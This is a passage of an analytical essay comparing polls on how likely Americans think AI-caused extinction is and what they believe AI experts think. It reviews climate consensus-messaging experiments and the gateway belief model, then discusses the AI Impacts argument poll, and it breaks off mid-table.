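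Even polls on the likelihood of extinction can differ by a factor of two. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites the Yahoo News survey of 1,770 adults, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that in a poll of 3,008 registered voters seven months later, only 27% thought extinction from AI was likely. Fear of AI probably didn't halve in that time. Registered voters differ from adults in general, and "destroy humanity" can mean the collapse of civilization as well as the death of everyone. Small differences in the answer choices could matter too.

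The Rethink Priorities polls show how much the answer format matters. In June 2023, when respondents typed a percentage, half of them put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 15% or more. An earlier poll offered verbal options, and an estimated 66% of Americans chose "not at all likely". If opinion didn't change between the two polls and people had the same period in mind, at least 16% of Americans would have to call a chance of 15% or more "not at all likely". Some people probably do describe percentages this way. Others may have typed 15% or 50% because they had no number in mind. A minority with very high estimates also pulled the mean well above the median, so the mean doesn't represent a typical respondent.

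Naming AI in the question can also make people more worried. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults about AI ending the human race, and 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat). When a later YouGov survey asked the same about "a technology", 41% were concerned, even though that question is broader and includes AI. AI researchers similarly gave a lower probability to extinction from any AI advance than to extinction specifically from losing control of AI.

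#### Worry and priority

AI ranks low when people must choose among possible causes of human extinction. YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults to choose up to three likely causes. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34% and a pandemic with 26%, while 16% chose AI. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause, and an estimated 4% of Americans chose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war. Like the London survey of researchers, these questions measure priorities rather than how likely people think extinction from AI is.

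The Argument's poll shows the same gap between seeing a risk and making it a political priority. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Another 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did name it. Most voters who named AI therefore seem to care about something other than extinction, perhaps jobs or electricity prices.

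Political differences have also grown. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. Overall, 17% of respondents called it "almost certain", with an even split between the two camps.

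#### Reasons for disagreeing

If many people thought that experts dismissed the danger, some of them might say so when asked why they weren't worried. Rethink Priorities found that 26% of Americans disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI, then ran a follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. The leading reasons were about AI and its importance relative to other problems. Many respondents thought other threats were more urgent, often adding that AI might become dangerous later. Another 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them saw other risks. Smaller groups argued that AI would stay under human control (8.8%) or wasn't capable of causing harm (5%).

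None of these themes is about expert opinion, which is a mild reason to doubt that most people who rejected the statement did so because they thought experts had rejected it. But it is weak evidence of what they believed experts thought, because people asked for their reasons usually talk about the subject itself. Someone who writes "we can just unplug it" may also assume that every computer scientist knows this.

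### A difference in views is not a misperception

The public and AI experts disagree about some things, but this does not necessarily mean that the public misjudges what experts think. In a 2025 report, the Pew Research Center compared a survey of AI experts with one of 5,410 American adults. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Giancarlo Pasquini, who worked on the report, described experts as "consistently more positive".

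This 39-point difference is between two sets of first-order beliefs, so it doesn't show that the public misperceives what experts think. If every member of the public correctly guessed that 56% of experts were optimistic, the consensus gap would be zero, but the public would still be 39 points less optimistic than the experts. People could know what experts think and have good reasons to disagree. They might think that experts will profit from AI while others lose their jobs, or that anyone who spends a career on a technology tends to like it.

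The public can also misjudge expert opinion on issues where the two groups agree. Pew Research Center found that experts and the public were both highly concerned about AI spreading inaccurate information, although the public was more worried than experts about job losses. If the public believed that experts didn't care about inaccurate information, there would be a large consensus gap even though the two groups' own answers were nearly the same.

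The same mistake is more tempting with extinction, because both groups have given probabilities:

1. The public's median estimate of the chance of extinction is 15%.
2. The AI researchers' median estimate is 5%.
3. So the public overestimates how alarmed the experts are.

The conclusion does not follow, because the first line gives the public's beliefs about AI and neither line gives its beliefs about researchers. Two people could both give extinction a 15% chance, yet one might think that researchers are complacent and would say 1%, while the other might think that researchers know frightening things they don't share and would say 40%. The first person underestimates the researchers' median by 4 points, and the second overestimates it by 35. A poll that records only people's own estimates would get the same result whether everyone in the country was like the first person or like the second.

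The numbers aren't strictly comparable either. Rethink Priorities asked about human extinction by 2100. AI Impacts' questions to researchers also covered permanent disempowerment, and most had no deadline, both of which should raise the answers. The true difference in views may therefore be larger than 10 points. A better comparison would measure that difference more accurately, but it still wouldn't include anyone's estimate of what researchers think.

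The argument depends on another premise, that people assume experts share their own view. In that case, anyone who says 15% also thinks experts would say 15%, and the public overestimates the experts' median by 10 points. Many people may well think this way, at least in part.

### Projection

When people don't know what others think, they often assume that others share their own opinion, which psychologists call projection. Someone who finds AI frightening may suppose that experts are frightened too, while someone who thinks the idea of AI causing extinction comes from films may suppose that no serious scientist believes it.

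Projection is rarely all or nothing, because most people have also picked up some information about experts. A simple way to describe this is as a weighted average:

guess about experts = *w* × own estimate + (1 − *w*) × outside information

Here *w* is the weight a person gives her own opinion. If *w* is 1, she projects completely, and if it is 0, she relies only on what she has heard.

If people fully projected their own views onto researchers, their guesses about researchers' estimates would match their own estimates in the Rethink Priorities poll. The median guess would be 15%, which is too high, but the most common guess would be about 1%, which is too low. Many people would therefore overestimate how alarmed experts are, while another large group would underestimate it.

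Partial projection could turn an overestimate into an underestimate. Someone might put the risk at 15% herself but have once read that most experts consider it remote, which she understood as 1%. If she weights both equally, her guess at the experts' median is 8%, which is too high. If she gives her own opinion a weight of only 0.2, her guess is 3.8%, which is too low. The two errors cancel out at a weight of about 0.29. Nobody has measured this weight for beliefs about AI experts, and what people have heard about experts surely varies, so the public's own opinion isn't enough to calculate its guess.

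A pollster could test whether people project their own views onto researchers. Liberals are now more concerned than conservatives about AI ending humanity, so if people project, liberals should also guess that more researchers are concerned. Three years earlier, when the two groups were about equally worried, their guesses should have been similar. If both groups' guesses are the same today, that would count against strong projection.

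A correlation between the two beliefs would not prove projection, however. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* notes that people who see wide agreement among climate scientists are typically more likely to believe that the climate is changing. They may be assuming that scientists agree with them, or they may have learned what scientists think and adopted it. Both beliefs could also come from a third source, such as the news programmes they watch. Under any of these explanations, people who are worried about AI would think more experts are worried too.

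Asking the same people repeatedly would help separate learning from projection. If a person's guess about experts rises first and her own worry follows, she has probably learned from the experts. The opposite order suggests projection. Annenberg already has a suitable panel, with 1,241 people who took part in both of its 2026 waves, and would only need to add a question. The study would need many participants because individuals' answers change a lot between waves. The correlation between people's answers in the two waves was 0.64 for the expected effect of AI on the country and 0.55 for how they felt about new data centers in their area. Guesses about experts would likely be even less stable, since most people have probably never thought about the question. An experiment that changes people's guesses about experts and then measures their own worry is a more direct test.

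People may also project their own views onto some experts and not others. Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans have no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, which suggests that people assume those leaders disagree with them. A worried person who hears "AI experts" and pictures university scientists might expect them to be as worried as she is, but if she pictures executives, she might expect them to be recklessly optimistic. This is speculation, but it is another reason for pollsters to specify which experts they mean.

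### Underestimating agreement and overestimating probability

"Do people overestimate or underestimate the experts?" assumes that there is one answer. A single respondent can do both, because expert agreement and the experts' median probability are different quantities. The easiest way is to know nothing about the subject. In Annenberg's June–July 2026 wave, 24% of Americans had heard little or nothing about AI. Many of them would have no idea what AI researchers think, and uncertain people tend to drift toward the middle of a scale. Suppose that one of them answers two questions:

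- What percentage of AI researchers think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks?
- What chance of extinction would the median AI researcher give?

A respondent might answer 50% to both questions. In Field's small survey, 77% of experts agreed with the first statement, so the respondent underestimates agreement by 27 points. The researchers' median on the second question was 5%, so the respondent overestimates it by 45 points. These errors arise because one correct answer is well above the middle of the scale and the other is close to the bottom, so neither means that the respondent has been misled about AI experts.

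He could also overestimate agreement if the first question instead asked how many researchers see at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, because 50% would then be too high. After interviewing the same man, a newspaper could report either that the public underestimates AI experts' fears or that it exaggerates them.

Someone with firm opinions can make the same pattern of errors. A woman who followed the news in September 2026 might be convinced that AI researchers know how dangerous their work is and continue anyway. She might guess that the median researcher puts the chance of extinction at 20%, but that only 40% of researchers think technical researchers should be concerned. She overestimates the first figure by 15 points and underestimates the second by 37.

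Her two guesses are consistent, but they imply a bleak view of researchers. If the median is 20%, at least half of researchers put the chance of extinction at 20% or more. If only 40% think researchers should be concerned, then at least 10% see a chance that high and don't think researchers should be concerned. She may find this easy to believe, since many Americans already expect developers to be careless. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that half of Americans expected companies to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, while 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

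The opposite combination is also possible. Someone might remember the famous names on the 2023 statement and guess that 95% of researchers think the field should be concerned, while assuming that they all put the risk at about 1%. That person would overestimate agreement by 18 points and underestimate the median risk estimate by 4 points.

The two corrections would show the woman that more experts take the danger seriously than she thought, but that they consider extinction much less likely than she thought. Among experts, 77% think researchers should be concerned, and the median researcher gives extinction a 5% chance.

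## How consensus messages work in climate research

Climate researchers have long recorded the public's guesses about how much climate scientists agree, and they can compare those guesses with the measured level of agreement. AI pollsters cannot yet do this. Climate researchers have also run dozens of experiments in which they correct people's guesses and then check whether belief, worry and support for action change.

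### What climate scientists think and what people guess

The standard message is "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening." The number is well supported. Leiserowitz and colleagues cite a review of six independent studies that found between 90% and 100% agreement among climate scientists, and a later study that found agreement as high as 98%. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov et al., 2024) gives a range of 97% to 99.9% for the peer-reviewed literature. The 97% in the message it tested came from an analysis of the abstracts of scientific papers. The share of papers that agree can differ from the share of scientists who agree, because some scientists write far more papers than others. The difference matters little here because surveys of scientists produce similar numbers.

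Americans underestimate the agreement among climate scientists. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, asked a nationally representative sample to estimate it. The average answer was 78%, a consensus gap of −19 points when measured against 97%, and only 12% of people said 95% or more.

Yale University and George Mason University have tracked public misperception of the scientific consensus on global warming since 2008. Among the 1,068 adults they surveyed in April 2026, 54% said that most scientists think global warming is happening, 25% said there was a lot of disagreement, and 19% said they didn't know enough to say. In spring 2023 the first two figures were 58% and 22%, a difference that could be due to chance. The 2023 survey also asked what percentage of climate scientists agree, and 20% of respondents knew it was more than 90%. According to CNN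 (2017), 11% knew this in March 2016 and 15% at the end of that year.

People in other countries also underestimate the scientific consensus on climate change. Većkalov and colleagues recruited 10,527 people in 27 countries, and 72% of them guessed too low. The average gap ranged from 8 points in Germany to 21 in China. The gap is probably larger among the general public, because most participants were volunteers recruited through social media and mailing lists, and 68% had a university degree. The American volunteers, for example, guessed 88.5%, about ten points higher than Orchinik's representative sample.

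### The gateway belief model

In 2015 van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues proposed the gateway belief model, which explains how correcting a guess about scientists could end up changing someone's politics. It describes a chain:

1. A woman reads that 97% of climate scientists agree.
2. Her estimate of their agreement rises, say from 78% to 90%.
3. She can't check the science herself, so she treats agreement as a sign of how strong the evidence is. She becomes more convinced that climate change is happening and that people cause it, and she worries more.
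4. Because she worries more, she becomes more willing to support public action.

Perceived consensus is the "gateway" because the message reaches her other beliefs through it. The model doesn't predict that people will jump from a percentage to a policy, and its authors expect each later change to be smaller than the first. The reason is that the links multiply:

effect on support = *a* × *b* × *c*

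Here *a* is the effect of the message on perceived consensus, *b* is the change in worry per unit change in perceived consensus, and *c* is the change in support per unit change in worry. Statisticians call the product of the three an indirect effect. The full model has parallel routes through belief and worry, and researchers add their products.

Researchers usually express such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. A d of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Suppose that a message raises perceived consensus by 0.5 standard deviations, that each standard deviation of perceived consensus adds 0.2 of worry, and that each standard deviation of worry adds 0.4 of support:

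- Effect on perceived consensus: 0.5
- Effect on worry: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10
- Effect on support: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04

Every link in this example works, but only 8% of the first effect reaches the end of the chain. An effect that small is hard to detect. An experimenter needs about 63 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.5, and about 9,800 in each group for a d of 0.04. An experiment with a few thousand participants could therefore find a large effect on perceived consensus and no detectable effect on support, even if the model were exactly right.

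### From message to perceived consensus

Van der Linden and colleagues first tested the model on 1,104 Americans. They measured people's beliefs and estimates of scientific agreement before and after a consensus message, while a control group read something unrelated. In 2019 the team published a replication with 6,301 people. Estimates of agreement rose in both experiments, more among conservatives than among liberals. Leiserowitz, who worked on both, told CNN that people's estimates go up 19 points after they learn that nearly all climate scientists agree.

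Other researchers have confirmed this first link many times. *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information* (Rode, Iqbal and colleagues, 2021) reviews the message formats that earlier studies tested. Plain text and a pie chart worked better than metaphors, such as a comparison with doctors who agree on a diagnosis. A picture of ten scientists, nine in green and one in red, had a positive but rather weak effect. A vivid video worked better than its transcript.

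Rode and colleagues tested whether a consensus message still works when it isn't the main point. Some of their 1,048 participants read a news article about climate change driving up the price of beer, and one version mentioned the scientific consensus in two sentences near the end. Readers of that version raised their estimates of the consensus about as much as people who read only the 97% statement, so journalists could correct the misperception in passing.

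### From perceived consensus to worry and support

In the 2015 experiment and its replication, people whose estimates rose also tended to become more convinced and more worried, and those whose worry rose tended to support action more. This is weaker evidence of cause and effect than it sounds, because the experimenters could randomise who saw the message but not whose estimate rose. People who readily accept the 97% figure may already trust scientists or may want to please the researchers, and either would also make them report more worry.

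In one vaccine experiment in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, a consensus message raised the level of agreement participants perceived among scientists by about 10 percentage points. People who perceived more agreement were also more supportive of vaccination, but the researchers found no evidence that perceiving more agreement increased their support.

In Yale's climate surveys, the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 74% to 68% between spring 2023 and April 2026, while the share who thought most scientists accepted it fell from 58% to 54%. Either change could have caused the other, or the news could have caused both.

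A safer method is to compare everyone who saw a message with everyone who didn't, because people are assigned to the two groups at random. This comparison measures the message's total effect, by any route. Rode and colleagues list several studies that found indirect effects but no total effect, including a 2017 study by Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how cultural identity affects views of science. Such a result can mean that the total effect is too small to detect, that something else about the message has an opposite effect, or that the indirect effect is only a correlation.

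#### The 27-country test

Većkalov and colleagues measured total effects in the summer of 2023. Participants estimated the agreement among climate scientists and then read a statement, supposedly drawn at random from a database of media statements. One group read the classic 97% message. The control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day, so remembering the number 97 couldn't by itself explain a difference between the groups. After a distracting question about the film *Dune 2*, everyone estimated the agreement again and reported their own beliefs, worry and support for action on seven-point scales.

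The table compares their results with those of two meta-analyses, which pool many earlier experiments. The meta-analyses use Hedges' g, which is nearly the same as Cohen's d.

| Outcome | Consensus message, 27 countries (Većkalov and colleagues) | Consensus messages, 43 experiments (van Stekelenburg and colleagues) | All types of climate message, US experiments (Rode, Dent and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
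| Perceived consensus | 0.47 | 0.55 | – |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 0.12 (belief in scientific facts) | 0.12 |
| Belief that people cause it | 0.10 | – | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.05 | – | 0.08 |
| Support for action or policy | 0.02 | – | 0.01 |

If one person were picked at random from the message group and one from the control group, the person who saw the message would give the higher estimate of agreement about 63% of the time (d = 0.47) and would be the more worried of the two about 51% of the time (d = 0.05), compared with 50% by chance.

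The effect on support is too uncertain to call zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.08 and includes the 0.04 in the example above. Većkalov and colleagues describe their evidence against an effect as weak, and they note that they couldn't test the chain because they didn't measure all beliefs before the message. Their results do rule out a noticeable effect of a single sentence on what people want governments to do.

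A third group read the classic message plus a second sentence stating that 88% of climate scientists agree that climate change "constitutes a crisis". The figure came from a survey of authors for the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. The addition made people more confident in their estimates of how many scientists see a crisis (d = 0.44). But it didn't make them more worried, more supportive of action or more convinced that there was a crisis than people who read only the classic message.

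Větškalov and colleagues suggest two reasons. Participants had already guessed, on average, that 84% of climate scientists see a crisis, so the message could correct their estimate by only 4 percentage points. And 88% may not be high enough to persuade people, because even a little perceived dissent can weaken a consensus message.

#### The meta-analyses

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message had an effect of 0.55 on perceived consensus and 0.12 on belief in the scientific facts. Belief changed about a fifth as much as perceived consensus, which is close to the value of *b* in the example.

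Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*, analyzed a broader set of 76 experiments with 76,033 participants. These tested messages about religion, national security and the economy as well as scientific consensus. Consensus messages had a small average effect of 0.09 on climate attitudes across 20 samples. Nearly all the other types of message also had weak effects, and Rode and colleagues found no significant differences between types.

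Their figure of 0.01 for policy support covers all types of message, so it doesn't test the gateway model specifically. It does suggest that climate messages in general have trouble turning belief into policy support, which is the model's last link. People can accept that the climate is changing without giving anything up, but a policy may raise their taxes, and they also have to believe that it would work.

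Messages that aimed to make people more sceptical about climate change had a larger effect (−0.29) than messages that promoted belief (0.08).

### Whether asking first creates the effect

Many consensus experiments begin with a pretest, in which participants state their views before seeing the message. In *Effects of consensus messages and political ideology on climate change attitudes*, Chinn and Hart (2021) argue that the pretest may produce the results. When they left it out, they found no significant total effects on climate outcomes.

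A pretest could affect the results in two ways. Participants who answer the same question before and after a message can easily guess what the researchers hope to see and may answer accordingly, which would make the effect an artefact. Alternatively, people may learn more when they commit to a number and then discover that it was wrong. Većkalov and colleagues had everyone estimate the consensus first for this reason, a technique known as "estimate and reveal". The learning would be real, but billboards and news reports don't ask people to guess first, so they would have less effect than the experiments suggest.

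Evidence from other subjects confirms that pretests can distort results. *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging* describes an experiment on medicinal cannabis in which the pretest changed participants' responses. Participants in all three conditions became less likely to agree that cannabis is an effective treatment, even though the consensus messages said it works for chronic pain.

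The first link holds despite the objection. The vaccine researchers found that perceived consensus rose by about 10 points both with and without a pretest. Rode and colleagues' experiment with the beer article had no pretest, and its participants still raised their estimates.

The evidence for the later links is weaker. Neither the article nor the plain 97% statement changed any other climate attitude in that experiment. In a pilot study with 472 students, those who read an article with consensus information believed more strongly in climate change than a control group. But the control group read no article, so the difference may have come from reading about climate change at all rather than from the consensus information.

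Većkalov and colleagues' results answer part of the objection. They asked about belief and worry only once, after the message, so participants couldn't change an earlier answer to please anyone, and the message still had small effects on belief. But everyone had estimated the consensus beforehand, and surprise at the true figure may have strengthened those effects. Cautiously read, the evidence suggests that consensus messages reliably correct what people think scientists believe, but have only a small effect on people's own beliefs under favourable conditions and perhaps a smaller one in ordinary life.

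### What people learn about the scientists

The gateway belief model treats scientists as a fixed source of information. Orchinik and colleagues argue that people also use the level of agreement to judge the scientists. If 97% of scientists agree, people may infer that the scientists are so skilled that nearly all of them found the truth, which is a reason to believe them, or that they all share the same bias, which is a reason not to.

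Researchers asked 847 Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that people cause climate change. At each level, participants rated how likely human-caused climate change was, and how skilled and how biased the scientists were. For every percentage point of agreement, belief in human-caused climate change rose by 0.24 points on a 100-point scale. At that rate, correcting the average American's estimate of scientific agreement from 78% to 97% would raise belief by about 4.6 points.

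For each extra point of agreement, participants also rated scientists who accept climate change 0.15 points higher on skill and 0.11 points higher on bias.

Orchinik and colleagues estimate that scientists' perceived credibility, mainly their perceived skill, accounts for up to about 40% of the effect of consensus on belief. The share was 45% in the main sample, 40% in a second sample of 521 people and only 9% in a third sample of 1,446. The range suggests that people use consensus to judge how credible the scientists are, but that how much this matters depends on who is surveyed and how the researchers ask.

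Participants considered all five levels of agreement, so many must have noticed that the researchers expected their answers to change. Even so, 26% tended to believe less in climate change as agreement rose. When agreement went from 97% to 99%, 54% lowered their belief. Some of them may find near-unanimity suspicious, but at the average rise of 0.24 per point, this step would raise belief by only about half a point, which careless slider movements could easily hide.

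Better evidence comes from a part of the study that gave randomly chosen people extra information. One group of 837 read a paragraph about the long history of climate science. They rated scientists who accept climate change as about 2 points more skilled than the control group did, and their own belief was 2.4 points higher at the same level of consensus. The paragraph may also have persuaded some readers directly, since a long history of research is itself a reason to take a finding seriously. Another group read about the safeguards that limit bias in climate science, which had no clear effect on belief.

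Landrum and Slater point out that a consensus message is an implicit instruction to believe what scientists believe, and that it works only if the audience finds scientists credible. The message may therefore fail with people who distrust scientists, even if they understand the number perfectly.

### The objection from political identity

Kahan has a more radical explanation for the weak second link. The Cultural Cognition Project's *They've already gotten the memo!* presents his argument that survey questions about belief in human-caused warming measure "who one is, what side one is on" rather than what people know. The answers indicate a person's politics as strongly as asking whether she is liberal or conservative. A Republican may know what climate scientists think and still answer that he doesn't believe in human-caused warming, because he takes the question to be about which side he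 is on. If so, telling him about the 97% again would be pointless.

The experiments fit this account fairly well. If belief expresses identity and perceived consensus reflects knowledge, a message should change perceived consensus much more than belief, and it does. But the gateway belief model also predicts a smaller effect on belief, so the main results can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

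Comparing political groups is a better test of Kahan's argument, which implies that conservatives should resist any change in belief more than liberals do. However, Rode, Dent and colleagues' meta-analysis found that the effect of consensus messages didn't differ significantly by political group. Većkalov and colleagues found that people on the right corrected their estimates of the consensus slightly more, mainly because their initial estimates were lower. This second result only concerns people's knowledge of what scientists think, which Kahan doesn't expect identity to block.

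The findings are not uniform. Orchinik and colleagues cite an analysis of 63 countries in which consensus messages worked among liberals but not other groups. On average, though, the messages worked in many countries. In *Communicating consensus among climate scientists increases estimates of consensus*, van Stekelenburg, Bleize and colleagues also found average increases in both perceived consensus and belief.

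American opinion divides much less along party lines on genetically modified food than on climate change. If political identity were the main obstacle, consensus messages should change beliefs about genetically modified food more. But Van Stekelenburg and colleagues' meta-analysis found very similar effects for the two subjects. Identity may still stop some people from changing their minds, but it is unlikely to be the main reason the average effect is small. The effect may be small simply because one sentence from a stranger rarely changes anyone's mind much.

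#### Reactance

Political identity could also make a message backfire. Reactance is psychologists' term for the irritation people feel when someone seems to be telling them what to think, and it can push them the other way. Some researchers have found that consensus messages provoke reactance, especially among conservatives.

Van der Linden, Goldberg and colleagues, who defend the gateway model, responded to Chinn and Hart in *The Effects of Consensus Messages and the Importance of a Pre-Test* (2021). They argue that reactance matters only to the extent that it affects people's final attitudes. A reader might resent the message and still find it informative.

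Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) pooled 20 consensus experiments with about 19,200 participants and found a small positive effect overall, with no evidence of a backfire among conservatives. The 27-country test also showed no sign of a backfire. If the climate messages had angered people, more of them should have quit right after reading one than after reading the sentence about dentists. Instead, 368 people quit after the dentist sentence, compared with 267 after the classic climate message and 296 after the longer one.

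### How long effects last outside the laboratory

Most experimenters measure beliefs within minutes of the message. Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, surveyed their participants again after 26 days. The effect lasted best among people who were doubtful or dismissive about climate change. Communicators most want to reach these people, who also tend to have the most to learn about the consensus.

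Većkalov and colleagues conclude from such studies that the effect on perceived consensus remains detectable for days or weeks. Much less is known about the effect on worry, which is so small on the first day that even a modest decline would make it undetectable. Repeating the message might help, but each repetition should add less, because people who already know the figure have little to correct in their estimates. In the 27-country test, the message changed estimates least among people who were already familiar with it.

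Kahan doubts that the laboratory results will carry over to a world where people hear competing messages and have a stake in the answer. Research on misinformation partly supports him. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* found that a petition denying the consensus largely cancelled the effect of the consensus message when people saw both. Warning people about the misinformation, which the researchers call inoculation, preserved up to two-thirds of the effect.

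The chain of effects in the gateway belief model can also run in reverse, which gives professional sceptics a reason to try to lower perceived consensus. PsyPost describes the smaller of the two experiments that Logemann and colleagues reanalysed, in which 207 people gave their views before any message, after a consensus message and, for some of them, again after misinformation. The misinformation lowered perceived consensus.

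*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that an inoculation text built around the scientific consensus had no detectable effect on belief in climate change. Participants already averaged 4.04 on a five-point scale, which left limited room for improvement. The study ruled out effects of 0.20 or more, but the effects on belief in the table above are all smaller than that, so the result is compatible with them.

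*Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) tested the message in short doorstep conversations. Research assistants read a script to 158 Americans, and beliefs shifted. Kahan's objection calls for this sort of evidence, but the sample is small. Even with two equal groups, an experiment of this size can reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.45 standard deviations, several times larger than the usual effect on belief. Either a conversation persuades people much better than a sentence on a screen, or chance inflated the result and a larger experiment would find a smaller effect.

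### Why climate was a favourable case

All these effects, even the small ones, were found on a subject unusually well suited to consensus messages. Climate scientists agree almost completely, and several teams have measured this independently, so a true message can give a number higher than most people's guess. If agreement were 60%, a true message would lower the average American's estimate from 78% to 60%, and the gateway belief model would predict less worry as a result.

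The scientists also agree on a settled claim. "Human-caused climate change is happening" is a claim about the present that researchers can check against measurements, and it means much the same thing to the scientists surveyed as to the public. "Climate change constitutes a crisis" is partly a judgement about how bad the consequences are and how urgently people should respond. Fewer scientists agreed with it (88%), and adding it to the message did not make the message more effective. There is no similarly settled claim about extinction risk from AI.

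Finally, most people underestimate how much scientists agree about climate change, so correcting them moves them in the direction communicators want. Whether people underestimate agreement depends on the audience as well as the subject. In Većkalov and colleagues' study, German participants' estimate of scientists' agreement that people are changing the climate was about 8 points too low, but they slightly overestimated agreement that climate change is a crisis, guessing 89% when the true figure was 88%. Correcting that second guess would, if anything, have given them a reason to worry less.

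## Experiments that tell people what AI experts think

Nobody seems to have published a preregistered test of a consensus message about AI catastrophe. Preregistration means that researchers commit to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, so they can't search for a flattering result afterwards. The existing evidence comes from two preregistered experiments about the benefits of AI, an experiment about expert forecasts of job loss, and an informal poll. Only the poll gave people experts' views on extinction, and it has the weakest design.

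### The AI Impacts poll

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young wrote a list of arguments that AI threatens humanity. They wondered whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to persuade the public, so they polled Americans. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds with about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main round. Each participant went through the same steps:

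1. Estimate the chance that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, will cause people to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered".
2. Read one of eleven arguments.
3. Say whether the argument was understandable, comment on it, and rate how compelling it was from 1 to 5.
4. Estimate the chance again.

One of the eleven arguments was a control. The poll introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

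The first round puzzled Grace and Young because 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. People often lowered their estimates while calling the argument fairly compelling. Each argument in that round had counterarguments listed under it. When Grace and Young removed these from two later rounds, estimates rose overall. In the main round, which had no counterarguments, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer twice. Excluding the control, the average rise was about 1.3 points.

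The most effective arguments were about familiar human processes getting out of control. In one, AI gives some people the power to impose values that others would find catastrophic. In another, it speeds up the invention of dangerous technologies. Arguments that cast AI as a rival, such as a second species more capable than humans, came next. Some of the least effective arguments were that AI developers don't understand how their systems work, that AI will intensify competition, and that anything with large effects carries large risks.

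The argument from expert opinion came last, behind even the paragraph about music. Grace found this interesting because people often cite expert opinion in public to justify concern about extinction.

#### How much the ranking can bear

Grace calls the exercise a "small and scrappy poll" and says it involved no careful analysis or error checking. If the 500 people in the main round were spread evenly, only about 45 read each argument. If all eleven arguments worked equally well, with 20% of readers moving up and 15% moving down, a typical group of 45 would have about two more people move up than down. But the groups would differ by chance, and in the worst of the eleven, about four more people would typically move down than up. Some argument had to come last, so last place alone is weak evidence that citing experts backfires.

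The answer format also affected the results. Participants gave their estimates in a text box, on a slider or by pressing a button for a range. Those with sliders changed their answers most, in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same number twice, so some of these changes probably didn't reflect a change of mind. The buttons could hide real changes. One covered everything from 5% to 25%, so a participant whose estimate fell from 24% to 6% would press the same button again.

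Buttons also produced much lower starting estimates. Young suggests that the options "<1%" and "1–5%" made small probabilities look more acceptable. Across all formats, the average starting estimate was 24% and the median was 11%. The median may also partly reflect the buttons, because AI Impacts replaced each range with roughly its geometric mean to calculate average changes, and the geometric mean of 5 and 25 is about 11.

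The ratings also don't help explain why people changed their estimates. All the arguments averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5, and the one about music was rated third most compelling. Readers may simply have agreed that AI will make a lot of music. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

### What the expert argument told people

The argument from expert opinion in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* consists of two statements. The first is that certain groups are best placed to judge the risk, among them people who study AI or its dangers, skilled forecasters and some social scientists. The second is that a typical member of such a group often sees a "substantial" chance, for example 5%, that AI will wipe out humanity or leave it comparably powerless.

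The wording varied. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives "0.4% to 5%" in the same place. The lower figure is close to the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. A commenter on the poll results quoted the 5% version, so participants may well have seen that one.

Neither version is a consensus message, because neither gives the share of experts who agree on anything. Both give a typical probability and an adjective, which pointed in opposite directions for many participants. "Substantial" suggests that there is reason to worry. But at least half the participants had started at 11% or more and then read that experts would typically say 5%, so an argument meant to alarm them also gave them a reason to worry less. A participant who had answered 24%, for example, learned that the experts' estimate was about a fifth of hers.

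The expert argument also gave no reason why AI might be dangerous. The more successful arguments described a way for things to go wrong that participants could picture and find plausible. Someone who already knew that some experts were worried would have learned little from the expert argument except the number.

### Averaging with the experts' number

The same reader, who took the argument to have pushed estimates down, suggested that people had moved toward the figure of 5%. A weighted average describes this:

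new estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × expert figure

Here *w* is the weight a person gives the experts. If *w* is 0, she ignores them, and if it is 1, she adopts their figure. The table shows how three people respond when they read that experts say 5%.

| Own estimate | New estimate if *w* = 0.2 | New estimate if *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 3% |
| 15% | 13% | 10% |
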